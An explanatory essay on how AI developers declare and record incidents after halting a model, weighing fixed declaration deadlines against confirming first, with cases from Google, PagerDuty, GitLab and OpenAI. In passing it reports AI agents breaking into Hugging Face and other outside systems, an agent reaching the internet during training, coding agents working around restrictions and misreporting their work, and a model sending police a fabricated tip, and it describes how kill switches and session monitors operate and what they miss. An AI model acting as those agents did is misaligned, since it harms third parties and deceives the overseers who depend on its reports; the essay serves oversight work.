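# Declaring and recording an incident after an AI system is shut down

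## What happens between an emergency stop and an incident record

Incident response is the organised work of dealing with a computer system that has failed, been attacked or caused harm. Security and operations teams have done this for decades, and AI companies now apply it to their own models, including models still in training. After an emergency stop, the immediate danger may be over, but someone must still decide whether an incident has occurred, open a record, secure the evidence and tell the people outside the company who need to know. Opinions differ on how soon they must do this and how much they must know first.

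### From alert to closing review

The sequence usually begins with an alert, which is an unassessed signal from a monitor or a person that something may be wrong. Many alerts have harmless causes. Some lead to a halt, which is an unplanned stop of an AI system, a training run or an evaluation (a test of what a model can do). A person or an automatic control triggers the halt because of feared harm.

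Declaration is the formal decision that the event is an incident. It gives the incident an owner and opens the incident record, a dated file that holds the facts, the decisions, the location of the evidence and any later corrections. The record is often a ticket in a tracking system.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition of an incident that most American organisations will meet, since it is the current revision of SP 800-61, the incident response guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an event as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a user logging in, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. "Incident" is a narrower term for something that endangers the confidentiality, integrity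 or availability of information without lawful authority, or that breaks a law, a security policy or a rule of acceptable use. An imminent threat of either is enough. Under the policy part of that definition, an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) could cause an incident just by leaving its test environment, even if it damaged nothing.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide whether to declare an incident by applying criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, taking known false alarms into account. Because some characteristics can be assumed, the organisation can declare an incident before it has proof. Nelson and colleagues set no time limit for the decision.

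In the NIST scheme, declaring an incident starts the response, and containment is part of the response. An emergency stop often reverses that order. The system is stopped before anyone declares an incident, which removes much of the pressure to declare one. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter on how the company manages failures in its services, describes such a case. On 22 May 2017 a developer noticed that the software in Google Home smart speakers was requesting voice-recognition data every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release of the new version, which had reached 25% of users, and filed a bug report. A colleague linked the fault to an older bug that, as the team later learned, explained only some of the extra traffic. The team asked for a higher limit on requests and restarted the release. By 3 June it had reached every device, and over that weekend half of users'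 requests failed. The team had restarted the release based on a wrong diagnosis, and at no point did anyone declare an incident or take formal charge of the response.

Evidence preservation means copying and protecting logs, outputs and the system's state before a repair or restart overwrites them. Nelson and colleagues treat the collected data as evidence, even though they accept that most incidents will never reach a court and may not need a formal chain of custody (a written record of everyone who handled an item).

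Notification means telling a party outside the response team, such as a regulator or an organisation whose systems the event affected. It does not include public statements or technical warnings shared voluntarily with other companies.

Restart approval is the recorded decision, by a named person, that a halted system may run again. The work involved varies widely, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows. OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, then built new evaluations and monitoring before restoring limited access. The new monitor can also pause a single session, in which case the user reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A quick review is less adequate when the feared harm is more serious. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*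 (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points out that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that made containment necessary.

The last step is a review, which produces a report on the incident, the response and the lessons. Software engineers usually call this report a postmortem. Not every AI developer commits to these steps. xAI, which makes the Grok models, wrote in its safety framework that it "may" shut a system down and "may" hold a post-mortem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats that wording as a weakness.

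### Three clocks

Claims about how fast a company responded can refer to quite different intervals.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the service halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job carries an identifier. Each time the job requests output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether that job may continue, and after a stop instruction it refuses the request. The delay comes from a cache that helps the service handle the volume of checks. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only after someone has detected the problem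 and decided to act, and that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test of the figure. OpenAI had already limited the time for that decision. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported a rule that staff must pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

A second time limit, the declaration deadline, is the longest time an organisation permits between a halt (or an alert) and the declaration that opens the record. Neither Google's advice to "declare incidents early and often" nor NIST's criteria specify a number. Two cases in the Google chapter show how long declaration can take in practice. When customers in Europe could not create new clusters on Google's Kubernetes Engine, a cloud service, the engineer on call received the alert at 6:41 a.m., checked that the fault affected real users and declared an incident at 7:06, 25 minutes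 later. At PagerDuty, a company that sells software for on-call teams, a fault in the servers that keep time set off a first alert at 7:53 p.m. on 6 October 2017. The engineer on call declared a major incident at 9:49, almost two hours and two further alerts later. Customers hardly noticed that fault, so the delay may have done little harm.

The third clock is for notification. Where a law sets the reporting period, the period starts when the organisation is legally considered aware of the incident, which may differ from the time of the alert, the halt or the declaration.

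An invented case shows how far apart the three can run:

- Monday, 14:02: a monitor sends an alert that an agent in a training run has contacted an address outside its test environment.
- Monday, 14:20: the engineer on call decides to halt the run and sends the instruction.
- Monday, 14:21: the model stops producing output.
- Monday, 16:50: a manager declares an incident, opens the record and names an incident lead.
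- Tuesday, 09:30: the incident lead's team searches the logs and finds that the agent logged in to another company's server.
- Tuesday, 15:00: the incident lead informs that company.

The agent stopped one minute after the decision to halt it and 19 minutes after the alert. The incident record was opened two hours and 29 minutes after the halt. The owner of the server was notified five and a half hours after the login was discovered in the logs, and nearly 25 hours after the alert. The developer could truthfully announce that it had stopped the agent within a minute, even though the owner did not learn of the login for a full day. In this example, nobody searches the logs until an incident lead is in place to ask for it, so declaring the incident later would probably have delayed the notification too.

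### Who does what, and how serious it is

Google adapted its incident response roles from the Incident Command System, which firefighters established in 1968 to manage wildfires. The incident lead, whom Google calls the incident commander, directs the response and is responsible for the incident record. Whoever declares the incident typically takes this role first and holds every other role until someone else accepts it. A technical responder (Google's term is operations lead) works on the system itself, and a communications lead sends updates and answers questions. PagerDuty also uses a scribe, who writes down each action, its owner and the time. PagerDuty records its conference calls so that it can reconstruct the timeline if the scribe misses something.

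The work is divided because an engineer in the middle of a repair cannot easily keep a log, and an incident lead who starts debugging stops coordinating. Declaring an incident promptly does not by itself organise the response. In the Kubernetes case, the engineer declared quickly and took command but did not set up a formal structure, and the first responders followed separate lines of inquiry until a more experienced colleague assigned roles about two hours after the first alert. Microsoft, in a security blog post about incident response for AI, adds that the person in command need not be the deepest technical expert, and that clear authority to decide matters more. Nelson and colleagues list appointing an incident lead as something to consider, one grade below their recommendations. They also note that the lead often has to protect the record, since it can describe weaknesses that an attacker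 could still use.

Severity levels rank incidents by the harm they cause or threaten, so that a team knows whom to alert and how fast to work. Nelson and colleagues recommend prioritising incidents by scope, likely impact, urgency and the people available, rather than by order of arrival. The factors they suggest weighing include how critical the affected equipment is and how easily the organisation can recover. A severity level is an estimate, and the team has to revise it as it learns more.

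Severity scales are less settled for AI. Microsoft gives the example of a model that produces wrong answers, which is more serious in medicine than in a trivia quiz, though the technical fault may be the same. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes for loss of control over an AI system. The lowest calls for measures such as automatic kill switches and isolation, and the highest for shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, even if this has catastrophic side effects. He designed the scale for disasters, and it barely covers a training run that an engineer can end with one instruction. Companies therefore still need their own finer grades for the events they are likely to face.

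### What differs when the stopped system is an AI

Most of this applies to AI unchanged, and Microsoft says this is true of ownership, containment and early escalation. The main differences are in what responders can find out and when.

With ordinary software, investigators can usually reproduce a failure by repeating the input, then check the repair the same way. An AI model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so an engineer who fails to reproduce a harmful output has learned little and cannot conclude that the alert was false. The outputs from the time of the event may be the only good evidence of it. For the same reason, Microsoft relies on sustained testing and a watch period after a fix, whereas a conventional patch might need only one test.

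The cause may also lie in training. Microsoft describes harmful behaviour that arises from a combination of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), the user's context and the documents a model retrieves. An investigation can narrow these down without isolating one defect, and Microsoft warns against delaying the response until the cause is certain. In its own three-stage procedure, responders try to reduce active harm within the first hour, look for wider patterns over the next 24 hours, and change the model or its filters later, once the investigation has produced something to act on.

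Many AI services also log little of what users type and delete it early to protect privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence. Microsoft advises companies to settle this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

Agents may also have acted on other people's systems before anyone stopped them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models and datasets. They also reached the systems of a Modal Labs customer and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week after it happened. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports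 that the company has since notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got round security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. Stopping the agents does not undo these effects, and part of the evidence is on machines that the developer does not control. The owners of those machines may be routinely deleting it because nobody has told them to keep it.

An AI incident covers more than a conventional one. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, lists the model, its data, prompts and outputs, the sources it retrieved from, its tool permissions and its authority to make decisions. Current practice does not yet cover all of these. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Response frameworks and playbooks for AI came third in the resulting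 list of the most cost-effective work still to do.

### A fixed time or an understood event

On one view, the record must be open by a fixed time after the halt, however little is known by then. It can start as provisional, and the incident lead may later downgrade or close it, giving a reason. On the other view, responders should understand the event before they declare an incident.

The general guidance partly supports each side. Google urges teams to declare incidents early, but also to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident. Nelson and colleagues suggest that certain alerts should open a ticket automatically, but that teams should declare an incident only when an event meets the criteria. An automatic ticket partly reconciles the two sides, although the Google Home team had a ticket from the first day and it did not help them much.

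If a record can wait until responders understand the incident, its timing depends on what "understand" means. Responders may know within minutes that an agent contacted an outside server, need days to learn what it did there, and never fully establish why. Requiring a record as soon as they know about the contact differs little in practice from setting a short deadline, but waiting until they know why it happened could leave the incident unrecorded indefinitely. The disagreement is about the hours or days when a team knows that something happened but can't yet tell how much it matters, and whether the team must open the record by a set time or may wait until it can tell.

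## The case for a fixed and short declaration deadline

People who want incidents declared early usually argue that a false alarm does much less harm than a real incident that nobody declares. Great Circle (2026), an incident management consultancy, reckons that a false alarm takes a few people a few minutes and gives them some practice. A serious problem that nobody declares goes on affecting customers, spreads, and gets harder to repair. Great Circle's advice is "When in doubt, declare!", and it borrows a flight instructor's rule that a pilot who wonders whether the fuel is running out should assume that it is. Google's *Managing Incidents* also says it is "better to declare an incident early", find a simple fix and close it than to start organising people hours into a growing problem.

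Neither Google nor Great Circle proposes a fixed time limit after an emergency stop, but their advice supports most of the case for one. "When in doubt" depends on somebody having a doubt and acting on it. When an engineer halts an AI system, somebody has already had a doubt serious enough to stop the work. On this argument, the company already has a reason to open a record and only needs to decide how many minutes to allow.

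A halt does weaken part of the argument against delay. Great Circle's argument concerns outages that get worse while people hesitate, and a stopped AI system is, with luck, no longer doing anything. If delay still does damage after a halt, the damage must come from something else, such as lost evidence, a careless restart or harm that the developer can't see. The Google Home failure of 2017 is a useful test because it also began with a stop.

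### Google Home, May and June 2017

The developer on call noticed the excess requests at 11:48 a.m. on Monday 22 May, because he happened to be looking at a traffic graph. He stopped the release and put the correct figure, 48 requests a day instead of one, in his bug report. Without a declared incident, no single person was in charge of finding the cause.

After a colleague blamed the older bug, the team resumed the release with a higher limit on requests. On Wednesday 31 May, when the release had reached half of all users, customers began to report that their speakers answered "OK Google" with an error message. The team raised the limit again and the errors seemed to stop. Meanwhile, a misunderstanding between the speaker and server developers sent the search for the cause in the wrong direction. By the next day users were saying the problem had gone away, so the team continued the release,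 although nobody had found the cause.

The last devices received it on Saturday 3 June, when few developers were at work. Users who were losing half of their requests telephoned, tweeted and posted on Reddit, but the bug kept its old priority until Sunday, when the support team raised it to the highest level. Even then, the team kept using the bug tracker to handle the problem. At 3:33 p.m. on Sunday a manager increased the limit again and the errors stopped, 13 days after the developer first saw the odd traffic. The team found the real cause shortly afterwards.

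Google concludes that an early declaration would have prevented the misunderstanding between the two groups of developers, led them to the cause sooner, and brought in other teams early enough to tell users faster. It adds that after the team first reduced the load, it should have held the release back until it knew the cause. The team stopped the harm three times, and after the first two it let the release continue.

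This is a company's judgement on its own failure, made afterwards. Google says that in its experience managed incidents end sooner, but it gives no comparison of declared and undeclared ones. It contrasts the failure with a success in 2015, when lightning struck the power grid near a Google data centre in Belgium four times within two minutes. Engineers declared a major incident as soon as they had established the impact, and Google lost only 0.000001% of the data on running machines. But the copies that Google kept in other data centres were much of the reason the loss was so small, so the case is less clear evidence for declaring early.

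The team had a ticket from the start, so the case is also evidence against a deadline that requires only a ticket. A deadline might have helped if it had also required one person to be in charge and accountable for the restart.

### What goes wrong between the halt and the record

A successful halt feels like a resolution because it ends the complaints and error messages that keep people working on a problem. At Google, each increase in the limit had this effect. Engineers then have an incentive to return to their planned work. Great Circle points out that time spent on incidents rarely earns credit in a performance review, and that managers seldom reduce an engineer's other commitments to make up for it. Staff at one company it assessed estimated that they captured only 75–80% of incidents and dealt with the rest in informal threads and side conversations. This is only one firm's guess,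 but Great Circle thinks most firms do worse.

The absence of visible harm after a shutdown can mislead an AI developer in particular. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of escalation criteria against ten incidents. They found a class of event in which the developer can see the trigger, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but not the resulting harm, because it happens on other people's systems. Criteria that require confirmed harm miss these events. Gomez and colleagues were designing rules for escalation between countries, and ten chosen cases can't show how often the problem arises. But their reasoning also applies inside a company. If the team couldn't see the harm even if it occurred, an uneventful afternoon after the shutdown is very weak evidence that there was none.

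A short deadline also matters because memories fade and data disappears. DZone, a trade site for developers, warns that the contents of a model's context window (the text it is working with), its hidden system prompts and its chains of calls to other services are lost unless someone has set up logging to capture them. It calls a quiet fix by a well-meaning engineer in the first minutes the most expensive mistake. Once an incident is declared, the incident lead can tell everyone to copy the data before repairing anything. Until then, nobody clearly has that authority, and an engineer who makes a quiet fix breaks no rule.

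This argument supports a short deadline but not a specific one. If the shortest-lived useful log lasts a day, opening a record after 20 minutes saves the same evidence as opening it after three hours. If a restart overwrites the log, the record must be opened before the restart, however soon that is. People's memories fade more gradually, but an engineer who writes down the order of events the same afternoon will get more of it right than one who tries a week later.

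A deadline that falls before the end of the shift also makes the person who saw what happened responsible for recording it. Google requires an explicit handover when a shift ends: the outgoing incident commander tells the successor that they are now in command and stays on the call until the successor confirms. In the invented example in *Managing Incidents*, an engineer receives an alert at 2 p.m., and a colleague takes command and keeps a shared document. At 6 p.m. they hand everything over to an office on another continent, which fixes the fault overnight. During PagerDuty's overnight time-server incident in 2017, the company changed its engineers and its incident commander every four hours. These handovers depend on a declared incident. Without one, there is no command to hand over, and the next shift finds only a stopped job and perhaps a chat thread.

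The person who decides whether to declare an incident may also have a reason not to. Great Circle describes managers who track the number of incidents and want it to fall, and engineers who respond by raising their private threshold for calling something an incident. In an AI company, the people best placed to judge a halted run may have configured the faulty test environment, or promised a release date that an incident would threaten. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, under the disclosure framework OpenAI announced in September 2026, researchers report misbehaviour by models to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. This moves the decision away from the team that ran the model, but the people who make it still work for the company that an incident would embarrass.

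A deadline makes inaction visible, though it can't remove that interest. Without one, a reluctant manager can avoid declaring just by waiting, and nobody can later point to when the manager decided against it. A deadline requires the manager to open a record and then close it under their own name, giving a reason that an auditor or a colleague can check.

Lastly, a system can go back into service without anyone's approval. Google's account of the Home failure doesn't mention anyone having to approve the release before it resumed. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them, an organisation should resume only when its leadership is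 satisfied with the risk, and should document the decision to recover and the remaining risk. A team that hasn't declared an incident can tell itself that these steps don't apply because it is just restarting an interrupted job.

A company could deal with the restart problem without a deadline by refusing to let a halted system run again until a record exists and a named person has signed it. I think this safeguard takes the least effort of any, since it gives people in a hurry to restart a reason to open the record. It fails when nobody wants to restart. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has said it will not resume training the model from its incident of 20 September 2026, and in a case like that the rule would never prompt anyone to open a record.

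### Time limits that organisations publish

Some software teams do publish time limits. GitLab's *Incidents*, a handbook page for the team that looks after the company's customer support tools, defines an incident as a problem that staff cannot resolve within ten minutes. The procedure is stricter than the definition, because staff create the incident record before they start troubleshooting. They may then work for 10 minutes on the most serious incidents before calling for more senior help, and for 30 minutes, 8 hours and 24 hours at the successively lower severity levels. They escalate by default when the time runs out, and if the person they call is unavailable, they go straight to the next level up.

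Under *Managing Incidents*, an event is an incident if it needs a second team, causes an outage that customers can see, or is still unsolved after an hour's concentrated analysis. These triggers work poorly for a halted AI system. A training run has no customers to notice an outage. The hour counts only while somebody is analysing the problem, so it never starts if the team considers the matter closed once the system is halted.

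No AI developer or standards body appears to have published a limit in minutes for opening an incident record after a halt. OpenAI has come closest, with limits on two related steps but not on opening the record. According to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*, it said in August 2026 that it expected its safety teams to receive alerts within 30 minutes of the detection of concerning activity. It also has a 30-minute rule on pausing a run. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed in 2025 promised to develop procedures for pausing training and for security incidents, but described no existing ones.

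Standards bodies have concentrated on who should act. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, includes a table of responsibilities in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). An engineer declares the incident and the incident commander is accountable for it, but the table sets no time limit for the declaration. National Law Review's summary of the American practices mentions no limit in minutes either, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST has not yet adapted its main incident response guidance to AI. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) says its document on the subject is not a list of best practices.

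Law and legal proposals are no more precise about when an incident must be recorded. Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, requires organisations that deploy or use an AI system to record a serious incident and "promptly" report it. The article, as quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), sets no specific deadline. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a limit of 24 hours from the discovery of an incident, but for telling a government agency rather than for recording the incident.

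Some vendors' playbooks include minute-by-minute schedules. Galileo's *AI Incident Response*, for example, has teams rate the severity and choose a response between the 20th and the 30th minute. But no one is required to follow a software vendor's template, so supporters of a deadline for AI have to take their number from elsewhere, perhaps from the 15 minutes that American nuclear plants have to declare an emergency, or choose one themselves.

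### What makes a deadline strict

A 30-minute declaration deadline needs a defined starting point. The control system can log the moment of the halt automatically, whereas people may dispute when someone "became concerned". But a deadline that runs only from the halt gives people a reason to delay the halt. In the incident of 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's contact with the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Mediafax reports that OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. A deadline tied to the halt would have started about two hours after human review began. It would be safer to start the deadline at the halt or at the beginning of human review, whichever comes first.

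No matter when a deadline starts running, it doesn't help with events that neither a monitor nor a person notices. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The tip went undetected for 72 days, and a deadline would not have shortened that time.

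The deadline also needs one person on a rota, rather than a whole team, to be responsible for declaring the incident. Great Circle suggests separating the report from the declaration, as emergency telephone services do when a caller describes what they see and a trained person decides what response it needs. In an AI company, the engineer who halts a run would only have to report it, and an on-call incident lead, preferably from another team, would declare the incident. Under GitLab's handover rule, which would work here too, an incident gets a new owner only once that person has acknowledged it.

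If the owner does nothing before the deadline, a provisional record should open automatically. OpenAI's rule on pausing already works this way, since the run has to stop unless somebody can show that the alert is false. Software could easily open the record, because the tool that stops a job has to identify it first. Given what happened with Google Home, though, an automatic ticket is not enough. The system should also call a named person and keep calling people further up the chain until one of them accepts the incident.

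Staff will sometimes miss the deadline, and each miss needs a recorded reason. Otherwise they drift from declaring incidents within 30 minutes to taking two hours, and nobody can say when the change happened. The reason might be a good one, such as the only person on call dealing with another emergency. If similar reasons keep recurring, the company can see that it has too few people on the rota or that the limit is unrealistic.

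Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone's favorite workaround* argues that approval steps, and reviews of whether a declaration was justified, make hesitant people hesitate more. A company that follows this advice would ask why a declaration came late but not question people who declared unnecessarily. A deadline that starts at the shutdown creates a worse risk, because it attaches paperwork to stopping. An engineer who expects every stop to bring meetings and a formal review may let a doubtful run continue. The remedy is to keep the process light for small events. GitLab, for example, requires a full review only for incidents at its two most serious levels or those that reach the third stage of escalation.

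Agreeing beforehand on what counts as an incident makes a short deadline easier to meet. Ortega proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a model, explaining why it poses no unacceptable danger of, for example, helping with a large cyberattack. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in that document. He limits the proposal to models already in public use, but the same method would suit a training run. If the developer has written that agents in a certain environment cannot reach the internet, evidence that one did is enough to declare an incident, and nobody has to debate its severity first.

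### The objection about empty tickets

People can meet a short deadline because the first entry needs only a few facts, such as what stopped, when, and on whose order, and the person who ordered the halt already has them. GitLab tells staff that the first version does not have to be "complete" and gives "Zendesk Triggers broken" as an adequate starting title. Google accepts a messy working document as long as people can use it. Some people will still meet the deadline by filing an empty ticket, as critics of short deadlines expect.

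The bug report of 22 May 2017 shows how useful a brief entry can be. It correctly recorded an important fact, that the speakers were fetching data 48 times a day. The mistake was in the explanation a colleague added later. If the developer had waited until he could explain the traffic, he might have recorded the wrong cause with more confidence. An early entry limited to what people saw is less likely to contain this kind of error.

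A deadline for the first entry does not ensure that anyone writes a second. GitLab handles this by asking staff to update its public status page about every hour, even if they can only report that they are still investigating. An AI company could set a time for the next update whenever somebody opens a record, so that an empty ticket becomes overdue.

Near-empty records can also be useful when combined. Gomez and colleagues tested a criterion that groups incidents with a common cause, so that several minor ones can add up to a serious one. They took the idea from the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, which require firms to add related incidents together. Suppose that five halted runs in a month each leave a two-line record of an agent contacting the same outside address. Any one of them might look like a glitch, and a team with no record of the first four would probably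 treat the fifth as a glitch too.

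## The case for confirming an incident before declaring it

People who would rather confirm an incident before declaring it doubt that anyone will read all the records if a company opens one for every alarm. In the strongest version of their position, the team briefly checks that something really went wrong before appointing an incident lead and calling people in, but doesn't need to know the cause. They argue that most alarms are harmless, that each declaration takes people away from the repair, and that an account written in the first minutes is often wrong. Staff who receive many needless incidents may also learn to ignore them, and then overlook a real one.

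### How many alarms are harmless

The best figures come from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where nine people protect a network with more than 17,000 users. They compared 115.6 million alerts from one monitoring tool, dating from April 2018 to July 2022, with the centre's reports on successful attacks.

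They then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards by cause. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of them, or about 0.01%. Failed attacks caused 27%. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected something the organisation had reason to allow, such as a weak encryption key on a machine about to be retired. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%, which may include attacks the centre missed.

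An automatic system blocked the source of 45% of these alerts, which still left nearly 14,000 a day. If the nine staff spent two hours declaring and closing an incident for each one, they would have about 27,500 hours of work every day. Someone therefore has to sort the alerts before anyone declares an incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe the same order for AI systems, with staff separating false alarms from genuine incidents as part of detection. They expect it to become harder to balance sensitive monitors against a bearable workload as AI systems grow.

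The 0.01% figure overstates the case for waiting, though. A single attack in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, so it probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,114, and the percentage is weak evidence of how many separate events were real. A halt is also a stronger signal than an alert. An AI developer would also want a record of some failed attempts, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and couldn't.

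The November attack gives some support for confirming first. An intruder broke into a server at 3:42 a.m., and the first alert followed two minutes later. At 7:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off. At about 8:10 the team confirmed that a file on it was malicious, and the study's timeline shows a ticket being created at the same time. The hour between isolating the server and opening the ticket did no obvious harm. The three and a half hours before anyone acted were more dangerous. Opening the ticket did not speed up the investigation either, since staff did not make the copy of the server that investigators needed until 23 December, six weeks later.

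Yang and colleagues measured the number of alerts, not how much attention analysts paid to them, so their study does not show that alert fatigue caused the slow start. The attack came at night, and the centre discovered most attacks during working hours, so thin staffing may explain the delay just as well. The study cites earlier interviews in which 18 people from such centres complained about the volume of alerts but, to the researchers' surprise, were not worried about false ones. There is much better evidence that analysts get too many alerts than that this makes them miss attacks.

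The study also shows how little a team can know early on. For the 28 attacks with usable dates, investigations took 53 days on average and up to 253. Across 227 attacks since 2002, only 54% of the final reports gave a starting time, and 78% explained how the attacker got in. A team that tries to fill in these details within half an hour will leave gaps or guess. But waiting for a full explanation is impractical too, because it took months for some attacks and never came for others.

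### A regulator with too many reports

Critics of deadlines can also cite Britain's experience after 25 May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began requiring organisations to report qualifying breaches of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. In a speech that September, *CBI Cyber Security*, Dipple-Johnstone (2018), then a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that the regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach did not need reporting.

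Some organisations reported to be transparent, and others because they believed they had to report everything. Some callers knew too little or could say too little. Dipple-Johnstone complained of a caller who said a breach affected many customers but whose company lawyer had not authorised them to say more. He advised organisations to take some time to gather information before deciding whether to report, which amounts to confirming first within a fixed time limit.

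The reports also made work for the people who received them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ICO closed 7,771 cases without further action in the first nine months, equal to 66% of the breaches reported to it. December 2018 was the first month in which it closed more cases than it received.

A case that needs no further action may still have been worth reporting, so 66% is too high as an estimate of needless reports. A better reason to doubt that the deadline caused the high number of British reports is that France, Italy and Spain had the same 72 hours but averaged only 307, 170 and 94 reports a month, while the British figures imply about 1,300. Pinsent Masons blames a lack of detailed guidance and a fear of fines. A company could cause the same over-reporting internally if it punished late declarations and left staff unsure what counted as an incident. If it did neither,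 the British experience would be a weaker warning, particularly since an internal record takes far less work than a report to a regulator.

The European Commission has since proposed relaxing the rule, so that organisations would have 96 hours to report a breach and would have to report only those likely to create a "high risk" to people. The proposal was not yet law on 20 August 2026 (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, 2026). The EU's data protection authorities support both changes, which EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* argues would reduce administrative work without weakening protection. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) thinks the extra day will make very little difference to most companies, because first reports will still contain few details. If he is right, most of the reduction in work will come from the higher threshold. A company with too many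 incident records should likewise change what counts as an incident before it gives people more time to declare one.

### OpenAI's thousand alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on the coding agents its employees use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and sends suspicious cases to people.

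Shapiro reports in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 monitor read tens of millions of sessions over about five months and assigned each a severity level within 30 minutes of its end. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level and went to human reviewers. Many of these had reached that level because OpenAI's own testers deliberately provoked the behaviour. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as coherent scheming by a model.

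A thousand cases in five months is six or seven a day. If each took two staff hours, reviewing them all would take about 13 hours a day, which a company of OpenAI's size has the staff to do. The volume is manageable only because the monitor passes on so few cases. OpenAI calls some misbehaviour common, including working around restrictions and giving users a false account of what the agent did, by which it means less than 1% of traffic. Even 0.1% of traffic would be more than 10,000 sessions. Some of them would probably meet the NIST definition of an incident, under which breaking a security policy is enough. OpenAI therefore already sorts cases before escalating them, using an automated monitor that does so within half an hour.

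These figures don't show how often a halt is a real incident. They cover alerts about sessions that had already finished, so nobody had halted the agent, and Shapiro doesn't say how many of the 1,000 cases proved genuine. The half hour also starts when a session ends, which may be long after the agent misbehaved.

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, but OpenAI says it cannot yet estimate how many cases the monitor misses. Other systems miss many incidents. In Illinois, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A team that checks an alarm by looking for other alarms may therefore dismiss a real incident.

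### When waiting costs less

Both sides weigh the harm of a needless declaration against the harm of a late one. As an illustration, suppose a needless declaration does harm *c*, a late declaration of a real incident does harm *L*, and a halt turns out to be a real incident with probability *p*. Waiting then does *p* × *L* harm on average, so the team should declare at once when *p* × *L* exceeds *c*.

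With *c* at 2 staff hours and *L* at 200, the threshold is 2 ÷ 200, or 1%. (The exact threshold is 0.99%, because the team wastes *c* only when the halt was harmless.) The table applies these values to three imaginary companies and counts two hours for every declaration.

| Halts a year | Real incidents | *p* | Declaring every halt | Confirming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 40 hours | 400 hours |
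| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 20,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

The company with 20 halts a year might have engineers who stop training runs by hand, and it should declare an incident every time. The company with 10,000 might have a monitor that automatically pauses individual sessions, nearly always for harmless reasons. Declaring an incident for each pause would cost it ten times as much as waiting for confirmation. Many AI developers will have both kinds of halt and will need a separate rule for each.

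A company can estimate *p* from its own past halts only if it has recorded the harmless ones too, and it needs many of them. After about 300 harmless halts in a row, it could be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%, assuming that the halts are independent and alike. A developer with 20 halts a year would need 15 years to record that many, and its systems would be very different by then.

*L* is even harder to estimate. People who want to confirm first can argue that it is small after a halt, because the system has stopped. If *L* is 20 hours instead of 200, the threshold rises to 10%. But an average of 200 hours could come from a hundred late declarations of which 99 cause no loss and one causes a loss of 20,000 hours, perhaps because an agent had broken into another company's systems. A team that has waited dozens of times without harm could conclude that waiting is safe and still be wrong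 about the average.

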